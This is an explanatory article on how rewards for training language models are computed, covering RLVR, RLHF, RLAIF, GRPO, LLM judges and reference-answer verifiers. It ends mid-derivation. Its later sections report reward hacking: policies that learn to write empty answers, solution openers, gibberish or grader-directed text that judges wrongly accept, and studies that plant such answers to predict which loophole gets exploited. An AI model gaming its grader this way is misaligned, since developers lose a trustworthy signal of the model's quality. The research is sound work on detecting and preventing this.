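# Rewards for open-ended writing and advice: reference answers, LLM judges, and the overlap of RLVR, RLHF and RLAIF

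## How a reward trains a language model, and what makes it verifiable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply it late in training, after the model has learned to continue internet text and to answer questions by imitating examples. The score, or reward, can come from several sources. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, for example, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the stored one. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

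A program can't check an essay, a short story or a reply to a worried patient against a stored solution, yet much of what people want from a chatbot is writing of this kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. Developers have therefore tried replacing the program with an expert's answer to compare against, a checklist or another language model's opinion. These substitutes bring RLVR close to two older methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which bases it on a model's. The open questions are how much of the program's reliability the substitutes keep and whether "verifiable" is still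 the right word for the resulting reward.

### Policy, rollout and reward

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that links temperatures to actions. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the choices that led to reward become more frequent, until the thermostat heats the room only when it is cold.

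With a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every response it could write and samples one, so it can give four different answers to the same question. A response sampled during training is called a rollout. Each rollout usually gets a single reward for the whole text, so a 600-word essay gets one number, with no indication of which sentences were responsible for it. Training then moves on to an unrelated prompt. Lambert points out that this is much simpler than the classical setting, where each action changes the situation that the next action has to deal with.

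Developers rarely let the policy chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as, so that training maximises the average of

reward(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The developer chooses β, and a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that the penalty is needed because the reward is an imperfect proxy for quality, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point to increase the reward will exploit the reward's flaws.

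### Comparing answers within a group

A reward means little on its own. Seven out of ten may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the training algorithm needs a baseline to set it against. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It has the policy write several rollouts to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of a rollout is its distance from that average, in standard deviations:

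advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and four rollouts end in 408, 398, 418 and 308. A program compares each with the stored answer, 408, and returns the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their sample standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 3) = 0.5. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5.

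In basic GRPO, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable the next time the prompt comes up, and a negative advantage less probable. So the policy shifts towards the rollout that ended in 408 and, more weakly, away from each of the other three.

Some implementations divide by four instead of three when they compute the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) follow this convention in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, and it would make the example's advantages about 1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, along with group size and reward diversity, among the factors that affect how variable and informative the estimate is.

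Diversity matters because a group provides no training signal when all its rollouts get the same reward. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of solving the problem and G is the group size. With p at one quarter and groups of four, about 32% of groups would provide no signal. A variant called DAPO discards these groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

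That division can magnify small differences when rewards are not simply right or wrong. Suppose a model scores four stories 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.0. The mean is 7.025, the sample standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, as in the multiplication example. A difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise, therefore affects the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be only 0.075 and −0.025.

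The arithmetic is the same wherever the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath* used rewards from a trained model, even though its subject was mathematics, and the work that named RLVR used PPO rather than GRPO. Readers therefore can't infer the source of a model's rewards from a report that it "was trained with GRPO".

### What the three names first meant

RLHF took its familiar form for language models with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. Lambert traces the modern version of the idea to 2017 research in which people chose between clips of a program playing Atari games. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the policy to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the policy's responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, and each pair served as a training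 example for a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. PPO then trained the policy to raise that number.

The reward model learns from people's choices between responses. Training fits its scores so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a gap of 0 means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Liu and colleagues explain that such data can determine only the gaps, since adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of this kind can therefore rank two letters, but it doesn't set a level at which a letter counts as good. Ouyang and colleagues also cautioned that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly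 their labellers and researchers.

RLAIF replaced some of those people with a language model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests without using human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles. For each comparison, they showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies and one principle drawn at random, and asked which reply was better by that principle. They used the probabilities the model gave the two options as the label. They then used about 183,000 of these labels in training a preference model, which is another name for a reward model.

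From that point on, the procedure was the same as in RLHF. The method was a hybrid from the start, because about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness still came from people. In both RLHF and this method, a trained model computes the policy's reward during training, but the methods differ in who made the choices that model learned from.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in their paper on *Tülu 3*, a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the RLHF objective, including its penalty, but replaced the reward model with a deterministic function that returns a fixed reward (10 in their runs) for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They acknowledged that others had already done this for mathematics; their contribution was to make it one stage in training a general-purpose model.

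Two of their three sources of prompts were collections of mathematics problems with known answers. The third consisted of ordinary instructions with an added constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on length. Many different texts can satisfy such a constraint, so RLVR included some open-ended writing from the beginning, although the program checked only the constraint.

These are the original definitions. Researchers now also use "RLVR" for much more than scores computed by programs, and they disagree about what the term should cover. RLHF and RLAIF were named for who did the labelling, while RLVR was named for a property of the score, so the three terms never classified methods by a single criterion, even as originally defined.

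### When a model does the scoring

A verifier is anything that decides whether a response is correct. A rule-based verifier is a program, and a model-based verifier is a language model that reads the response and judges whether it is correct. Either may score rollouts against a reference answer, which is a response that developers store with the prompt and treat as correct or good.

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares responses, with or without a reference answer. It usually follows written instructions, whereas a reward model learns its standard from labelled examples. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response on its own, perhaps from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two responses. The developer then has to turn wins and losses into a reward, for instance by scoring each response on how many other rollouts in its group it beats.

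LLM judges have known biases. Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that they prefer longer responses, responses in a certain position (often the first) and their own writing, and that they judge poorly on questions they could not answer themselves.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a response meets the first and the last, its reward is 7 out of 10. Wolfe observes that using a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check is the same as RLVR. On this view, rubric-based rewards and RLVR differ in degree, depending on how much judgement each criterion requires.

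A model can raise any of these scores without improving in the way developers wanted to measure, which is called reward hacking. Bai and colleagues saw an early case when they trained their policy for too long. It began adding stock phrases to most of its replies to hostile prompts, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The phrase spread because the preference model did not penalize it.

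To catch this, researchers often use two judges. The training judge supplies the reward, and a stronger gold judge, kept out of training, estimates the true quality. If the training judge's scores climb while the gold judge's stay flat, the policy has probably learned to raise the training judge's scores without writing much better answers. The gold judge is also a model, though, and can share the training judge's biases. If both favor long answers, padding the text will raise both scores.

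### What "verifiable" bundles together

People call a reward verifiable for several reasons at once, and the reasons are separable. There are at least four properties in the bundle:

- Independence: a correct answer exists apart from anyone's taste.
- Repeatability: the same response always gets the same reward.
- Contestability: an outsider can recompute the reward and, if it is mistaken, show that it is.
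- Completeness: the verifier accepts every acceptable answer.

A multiplication problem comes close to having all four, which may be why the single word "verifiable" seemed enough. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 regardless of anyone's preferences. A program that compares two numbers gives the same result every time. If someone stored 406 as the reference answer by mistake, anyone could prove the error by working out the product by hand.

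Completeness is a weakness even here, because the verifier can reject correct answers. For school arithmetic problems, the verifier in *Tülu 3* extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. If the stored answer is 408, a response that ends with "the total is 408, or 17 boxes of 24" would get no reward, because its last number is 24. A response with nonsensical working that ends with 408 would get the full reward. This opposite error matters at least as much in training, since the policy learns from whatever the verifier accepts.

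Suppose a programming task asks for a function that returns the most common word in a text, and ten tests decide the reward. Each test is a text with its expected output. The tests accept any working program, however it is written, while a comparison with one stored program would reject nearly all of them. But the task doesn't specify how to break ties. If two words are equally common and the test expects the one that comes first in the alphabet, a program that returns the other fails even though it did nothing wrong. The reward may also vary between runs, because tests often have a time limit and a slow program may pass on an idle machine but fail on a busy one.

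The same task shows that contestability has two parts, being able to recompute a reward and being able to refute it. A program that merely stores the ten expected outputs passes every test. An outsider can easily recompute its perfect score by rerunning the tests, and can easily refute that score with an eleventh text on which the program fails. The refutation works because the task determines the right output, except when there are ties, even for texts outside the tests.

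Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of condolence, in fewer than 150 words, to a colleague whose father has died. A program can check the word count. The check is repeatable, anyone can confirm the result, and every letter of the right length passes, so this is a verifiable reward under the definition in *Tülu 3*. But any shopping list under 150 words would also get full marks, because the check doesn't measure whether the letter consoles. Readers may disagree about whether a memory of the dead man is touching or presumptuous, and no fact settles which of them is right. Even on InstructGPT's mix of requests, two trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

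Using an LLM judge to score the letter restores some of the properties. With fixed weights, fixed instructions and the randomness switched off, a judge can give the same letter the same score each time, barring small numerical differences between machines. If its developers publish the weights, instructions and settings, an outsider can recompute the score. But she usually cannot show that a 6 should have been an 8, because her own judgment, or a second judge's, would only be another opinion.

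A rubric helps her a little. If one criterion is that the letter names the father, and the judge marks it unmet although his name is in the second line, she can point to a plain mistake. But whoever wrote the rubric still had to decide whether a good letter should name him.

The developers could instead store one admired letter and reward closeness to it. If they measure closeness by counting shared words, the reward is repeatable and anyone can recompute it, but it loses completeness because most good letters of condolence share few words with any particular one and so score low. Wolfe argues that reference-based scoring has this problem in general: when a prompt has many good answers, distance from the chosen one is a poor measure of quality. A reference answer works better when the question has a factual answer written in sentences, as many university exam questions do.

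## Exam answers in free text: a model compares the response with an expert's answer

A university exam question can have a definite answer that takes a phrase to state. For example, one question in ExamQA, a large collection of Chinese exam questions, is about which physiological processes can occur in certain wheat leaf cells in the light. The stored answer is "Production of ATP and [H]". A teacher would accept "the cells make ATP and [H]", but a program that looks for the stored phrase would mark it wrong.

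Su, Yu and colleagues at Tencent and Soochow University (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, estimated how many exam questions a rule can grade. In mathematics, only 60.3% of the reference answers they analysed were a single number or expression, which a program can check fairly easily. Across a mix of subjects, the share was 45.4%. They proposed having a language model compare each response with the expert's answer, and trained a small model to do it.

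### What string matching gets wrong

Even in mathematics, the same value can be written in many forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle but different strings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose stored answer is 448/15625. The policy's output was 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the rule-based verifier rejected it. Across 500 problems, that verifier rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

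This pattern is typical. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and cites measurements of rule-based checking. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Su and colleagues tried two rules as baselines. The binary rule gives a reward of 1 if the response contains the stored answer, and 0 otherwise. The other uses Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both.

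The wheat question shows why word overlap makes a poor reward. The correct response "The cells make ATP and [H]" shares three words with the stored answer, out of eight distinct words across the two, and scores 0.38. The wrong response "Consumption of ATP and [H]" shares four out of six and scores 0.67, because it has the same grammatical structure as the stored answer.

### From a yes or no to a probability

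The model-based verifier gets the question, the reference answer and the last non-empty line of the response. Its instructions are to approve the response only if the final answer matches the reference, and to reject anything unclear or incomplete. It gives its verdict without an explanation. In the formulas, the verdict is a single token, 1 or 0.

The binary reward is simply the verdict:

reward = 1 if the verifier outputs "1", otherwise 0

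The soft reward uses the probabilities that the verifier gave to "1" and "0" before it sampled a verdict. In the revised version of the paper, the formula is

reward = P("1") / (P("0") + P("1"))

Suppose the verifier gives "1" a probability of 0.70, "0" a probability of 0.25, and all other tokens the remaining 0.05. The soft reward is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The binary reward is 1 if the verifier samples "1", which it does 70% of the time.

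The 2025 formula was slightly different. It used P("1") when the sampled verdict was "1", and 1 − P("0") when it was "0". In the example, a response would receive a higher reward if rejected (0.75) than if approved (0.70). This anomaly is tiny when the verifier puts almost all its probability on the two permitted tokens, and the revised formula removes it.

Soft rewards let training distinguish between responses that get the same binary reward. Suppose four rollouts for the same question get soft rewards of 0.95, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.02. If the verifier always outputs the more likely token, their binary rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives them advantages of 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. With the soft rewards, the advantages are about 1.21, 0.33, −0.42 and −1.12, so the policy shifts mostly towards the response that the verifier rates most likely to be correct.

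A soft reward of 0.60 is the verifier's confidence that the response matches the expert's answer, not a measure of how much of the response is correct. The verifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and it can give a middling score to a correct answer that is oddly phrased.

### Training a small verifier from a large one

Su and colleagues first used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as the verifier. Running a model of that size on every rollout takes a lot of compute. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists a verifier's memory use during training as one of its drawbacks, and instead uses the policy's own probability of producing the reference answer as the reward.

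A smaller verifier takes less compute, but an ordinary small model did the job badly. On mathematics, policies reached 58.8% with an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter judge and 62.7% with the 72B one. In a later experiment with soft rewards on the multi-subject questions, results with the small judge varied widely by training algorithm. Two algorithms left the policy at 10.9% and 0.3%, below the 15.0% it had scored before training, while a third reached about 27% with either judge. The researchers' explanation is that small models often assign low probabilities to correct responses even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right.

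They therefore trained the small model to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. It took three steps:

1. They trained a 7B policy on 40,000 questions, sampling four responses to each. The 72B model marked all 160,000 responses as matching the reference or not, and these marks were the reward.
2. They kept the responses and marks, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the mark.
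3. They started again from an untrained policy, on different questions, with the new 7B verifier supplying the reward.

The responses came from a policy that was improving as it trained, so they varied in quality and included the formatting mistakes that a verifier must handle in practice. No person labelled them, and the experts contributed only the reference answers, which already existed.

*General-Reasoner* (2025) applied a similar method to reasoning questions in many subjects. According to *RLPR* (2025), General-Reasoner's developers distilled their verifier from Gemini 2.0, a Google model.

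### The results

The mathematics questions came from Chinese educational websites and covered elementary, middle and high school. Their reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words because many included solution steps or had several parts. The multi-subject questions came from ExamQA and covered at least 48 college-level subjects, including medicine, law, economics and civil engineering. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated both sets into English.

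For each set, Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions and tested it on others, 9,000 in mathematics and 6,000 in the multi-subject set. Before training, it scored 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% on the multi-subject questions. Fine-tuning it to imitate the stored answers raised the scores to 45.7% and 23.1%.

They then tried each reward with three training algorithms: REINFORCE, a variant called REINFORCE++, and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt, much as GRPO does. Each cell in the table below shows the percentage correct in mathematics, followed by the percentage correct on the multi-subject questions.

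| Reward | REINFORCE | REINFORCE++ | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, binary | 57.2 / 24.2 | 56.5 / 25.0 | 58.5 / 26.3 |
| Rule, soft (word overlap) | 41.7 / 20.3 | 46.2 / 21.4 | 44.6 / 16.6 |
| 72B judge, binary | 62.7 / 26.6 | 61.6 / 30.3 | 61.6 / 28.4 |
| 72B judge, soft | 62.3 / 30.3 | 61.2 / 28.8 | 62.4 / 30.6 |
| 7B verifier, binary | 62.5 / 27.3 | 62.0 / 29.1 | 63.0 / 28.1 |
| 7B verifier, soft | 62.2 / 31.2 | 61.3 / 29.0 | 62.9 / 30.0 |

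In mathematics, reinforcement learning with the simple binary rule added 13 to 15 points, and replacing the rule with a model added another 3 to 6. On the multi-subject questions, the rule did only slightly better than imitation, and the model-based rewards did 2 to 7 points better than the rule.

The small verifier performed about as well as its teacher, the 72B judge, throughout. Its best multi-subject score was 31.2%, compared with 30.3% for the judge using the same algorithm. This is weak evidence that the small verifier is better, because with 6,000 questions the sampling error on a score near 30% is about 1.2 points either way, and the table has only one result per setting.

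Soft rewards made no real difference in mathematics. On the multi-subject questions, they improved results with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE++, however, they barely changed the 7B verifier's result and lowered the 72B judge's result by 1.5 points.

The clearest difference between rules and models appeared when the researchers used more data. This experiment used RLOO and binary rewards:

| Training questions | Rule, mathematics | 7B verifier, mathematics | Rule, multi-subject | 7B verifier, multi-subject |
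|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

In mathematics, the policy trained with the rule had almost caught up by 60,000 questions, but its score then fell by more than 11 points. On the multi-subject questions, it got worse at every step and ended barely above the untrained model. Su and colleagues blame the rule's inability to handle unstructured answers, but they report no analysis of what the policy had started to write.

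Rejecting correct answers would at least slow learning, and Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular questions can gradually lower accuracy. A policy could also exploit a rule that only looks for the stored phrase, for example by putting several candidate answers in its last line, which the test judge would reject as unclear. Either process could produce the falling scores, and the published figures are not enough to tell the two apart.

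### What the 2026 version added

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) revised *Crossing the Reward Bridge* for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They removed the 60.3% and 45.4% figures, moved most of the mathematics results to an appendix, and replaced REINFORCE++ with GRPO in the multi-subject table. With GRPO, the binary rule scored 22.6%, the 7B verifier's binary reward 25.0% and its soft reward 30.3%.

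The ACL version claims that soft rewards consistently beat binary ones. This holds in its multi-subject table, where the gains range from 1.5 to 5.3 points. But the 2025 table also included REINFORCE++ results that contradict the claim, and the revision left them out.

A more useful addition is a set of established benchmarks on which the policy had not trained. Many have numerical answers or lettered options, so scoring them depends much less on a judge's opinion. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 38.9% before training, 49.6% after training with the rule, and 50.6% after training with the 7B verifier. On three general benchmarks, the averages were 26.8%, 31.7% and 34.0%, in the same order. Training on exam questions therefore improved the model beyond those questions, but the verifier's advantage over the rule was only 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points on the general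 benchmarks.

The revision also tried other starting models, but the trends were less consistent across Qwen and DeepSeek models than it claims. After training on mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 49.3% with the rule, but only 23.1% with binary rewards from the 7B verifier and 40.6% with soft ones. The 72B judge gave about the same result as the rule. The 7B verifier may have done worse because it had learned from responses written by a Qwen policy and judged another model's style less reliably. If so, a distilled verifier may need new training data whenever the policy changes.

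### How far the graders agree

Using a model as a verifier makes sense only if its verdicts are reliable. Su and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 30% of answers correct and give the same verdict on 95% of all answers. If they assigned those marks at random, they would agree on 58% of answers (0.3² + 0.7²). Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, (0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.88.

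The 2025 version reported a kappa between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o of 0.864 in mathematics and 0.881 on the multi-subject questions. The two models usually reach the same verdict, but this could also happen if they made the same mistakes.

The ACL version added human graders. On 500 multi-subject answers, the 72B model agreed with them 92.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.827, and GPT-4o did about as well. Agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, which include clinical medicine and pharmacy. There the 72B model matched the human verdict on 89.1% of 98 answers, with a kappa of 0.726. The appendix doesn't report the human graders' expertise or whether the model's errors were mostly answers it wrongly accepted or answers it wrongly rejected.

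Judges can be far less accurate than this one. In the 500-problem mathematics test described earlier, the LLM judge wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81, so about half its verdicts were wrong.

The human check covered the 72B judge and GPT-4o, but not the 7B verifier that supplied the rewards. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested that verifier on 2,500 reasoning questions. Its agreement with GPT-4o was high, with a kappa of 0.91, but it sometimes approved responses that contained no answer. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the test is not fully independent.

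### The same model at both ends

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded both the 160,000 responses used to train the small verifier and the final test. If it tends to accept a certain kind of vague answer, the small verifier will probably learn to accept it too, and the policy will learn to write it. The 72B model will then mark those answers correct in the final test, which gives this policy an advantage over one trained with the rule.

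This bias could explain some of the gap between the two rewards. The 72B model disagreed with people on about 7% of answers, and the largest multi-subject gap in the 2025 table is seven points. For bias to explain all of that gap, nearly every error would have to favour the model-trained policy, which seems unlikely. The outside benchmarks also suggest that some of the improvement is real. Having people or GPT-4o grade the final policies could have settled much of the question, but neither version reports accuracies from such a test.

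The format of the test complicates another of their claims, that a 7B policy outperforms much larger models. In the 2025 table, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 47.4% in mathematics and 22.6% on the multi-subject questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained specifically to reason, scored 26.6% in mathematics, far below the untrained 7B model's 43.4%. It is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics than the 7B model. The judge is given only the last line of a response, so a model that spreads a three-part answer over three lines may fail even if every part is right. Reinforcement learning would train the policy to put its whole answer on that line, and the larger models had no such training.

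### Which properties survive

The reference answers came from people who set exams, and the verifier only has to decide whether a response matches. As with a mathematics problem, the correct answer exists before the verifier assesses the response, so the reward keeps much of its independence from the verifier's judgment.

ExamQA weakens this independence a little, because its questions were originally multiple choice. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options and asked for the answer in free text. In one question, the test-taker must say what an activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments "belongs to", and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". A test-taker who saw the four options could pick the best fit, but without them "group counselling" seems just as reasonable, and it doesn't match the reference.

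An engineering question in the set asks for two safety factors of a retaining wall, but gives the unit weight of the soil and not of the wall. Calculating the factors therefore requires assuming the wall's unit weight. The answer key is still objective in the sense that everyone can look it up, but it can't be derived from the question alone.

The binary verdict is a random draw, so a borderline response can get 1 one time and 0 the next. The revised soft reward gives the same response practically the same score each time because it involves no random draw.

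An outsider with the verifier's weights can recompute a reward and use the reference answer to challenge it. If the stored answer is "2.67; 1.73" and the verifier rejects "2.67 and 1.73", she can prove the verifier wrong. Answers in words leave more room for dispute. One philosophy question asks what a passage by Laozi implies, and the stored answer is that it "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". Two careful graders might disagree about whether "he undervalues experience" means the same thing.

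Completeness improves the most, since the verifier can accept paraphrases that a rule would reject, but only if they paraphrase the one stored answer. That restriction is small when the answer is about four words long, the average in the multi-subject set. The ACL version cautions that its evidence on agreement doesn't extend to long, complex references.

Advice is harder to grade against a reference answer, even a short one, because good experts can disagree. If one good doctor would tell a patient to have a knee operation now and another would suggest trying physiotherapy first, a verifier using the first doctor's answer as the reference would mark the second's wrong, however accurately it compared them.

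## When a judge marks an empty answer correct

Some judges mark a response correct when it contains no answer at all, even though they are given the question and the right answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases that introduce a solution, but the judge kept rewarding it.

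They then tried ten empty responses on five sets of questions. Some were openers like these, and others were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The judge from the collapsed run, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted 66.8% of them on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. Yet the 72B judge agreed closely with people on ordinary attempts at the same kinds of question (a kappa of 0.88). Testing agreement on ordinary responses can't show how a judge treats responses that models almost never write.

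The 7B verifier that Su and colleagues distilled from this judge accepted far fewer of the empty responses, 1.1% on average, although it accepted one of them 11.5% of the time on one set of questions. Zhao and colleagues reduced the average to 0.1% by adding 20,000 first sentences of solutions, all labelled as wrong, to the verifier's training data.

Other remedies were less dependable. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, and taking the majority of five verdicts, helped the 72B judge a little but made an ordinary 7B judge worse. Hiding the question from the 72B judge cut its average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. A judge that sees the question may sometimes solve it and credit the response with the answer, though nobody has established this.

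### A flaw that the policy never finds

A judge's flaws matter in training only if the policy comes across them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* fine-tuned a 1.5B model as a verifier, which made it more accurate. After about 450 steps of training the policy, the reward from this verifier shot up, but GPT-4o's verdicts on the policy's answers showed no such jump. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. Without the fine-tuning, the same 1.5B model also accepted many empty answers when tested directly, but the policy never exploited this flaw. The paper suggests that the policy was not strong enough to do so.

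Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a more specific explanation. Training can reinforce an empty answer only when the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates and call the result exposure. Expressed per training step, it is

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this kind × false-positive rate for this kind

Exposure is the number of rewarded empty answers to expect in each step at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 2% of them merely claim to be correct, and the judge accepts 60% of those, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. If another 0.5% are stray symbols, and the judge accepts 90% of those, the exposure is about 1.2. The policy would initially collect more than twice as many rewards from bare claims as from stray symbols, although testing only the judge would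 make the symbols look like the bigger problem.

### Planting empty answers at known rates

Lyu and colleagues found only 19 empty answers in 174,760 responses from the study's policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so they trained it to write more. They took 2,000 of its correct answers, replaced about a quarter of them with empty ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. The empty answers were of 14 kinds, including stray symbols, solution openers, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness, and text made to look like an instruction to the grader.

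Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. An empty answer that a judge readily accepts was therefore common in one version and rare in another. This separated how common an empty answer is from how readily a judge accepts it, two factors in exposure that might otherwise rise and fall together.

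Before reinforcement learning, they sampled each version to see how often it wrote each kind, and tested how often each judge accepted one example of that kind across 471 problems. They recorded the resulting exposures as predictions, then trained with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 32 problems with eight rollouts each, and the judge's verdict was the only reward.

All the problems had integer answers, so a program could compare the policy's final answer with the stored one. The researchers kept this program out of the reward and used it to find wrong answers the judge had accepted. They recorded an exploitation when the share of such answers of one kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

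Of the 36 main runs, 24 tested four judges on hard and easy problems with each version of the policy. Nine tested three other judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls with nothing planted.

### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of empty answer with the highest exposure. That kind had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two.

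The researchers also tested how well different scores separate the kinds that a policy exploited from those it left alone. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pick at random one case in which the policy exploited a kind of empty answer and one in which it didn't. AUROC is the probability that the exploited case has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. These are the results for the 24 runs with the first four judges:

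| Score, measured before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the kind | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The last figure means that choosing the judge that is most accurate on ordinary answers would have been slightly worse than choosing at random. But accuracy could hardly have done well in this test, because it gives all 14 kinds of empty answer the same score under a given judge. The false-positive rate does almost as well as exposure. Both easily rule out the many kinds that a judge almost never accepts. Also, only nine of the 336 cases in the 24 runs were exploited, so the advantage of exposure is clearer in the predictions of which kind comes first.

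Six further runs tested those predictions more directly. The researchers planted only two kinds in each run, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs that exposure ranked differently from one of its two factors. One pair closely resembled the invented example above. The policy wrote unsupported claims of authority 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted 61% of them. It wrote promises of a proof 0.6% of the time, and the judge accepted 90%. Exposure was 3.3 for the claims of authority and 1.4 for the promises of a proof, and the policy exploited the claims of authority first. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit first.

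It doesn't predict what happens later. In three of the four runs where the more common kind came first, the other kind eventually replaced it. By then the first kind made up most of each group, so the group's average reward was roughly that kind's acceptance rate. A kind that the judge accepted more often could therefore beat the average.

Fixing one flaw can also expose another. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the kind of empty answer the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different kind instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

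### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All 12 exploited runs used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There was no exploitation in 12 runs on easy problems, which the original policy had solved five to seven times. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the difference.

Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q) / 7). An accepted response therefore has the advantage

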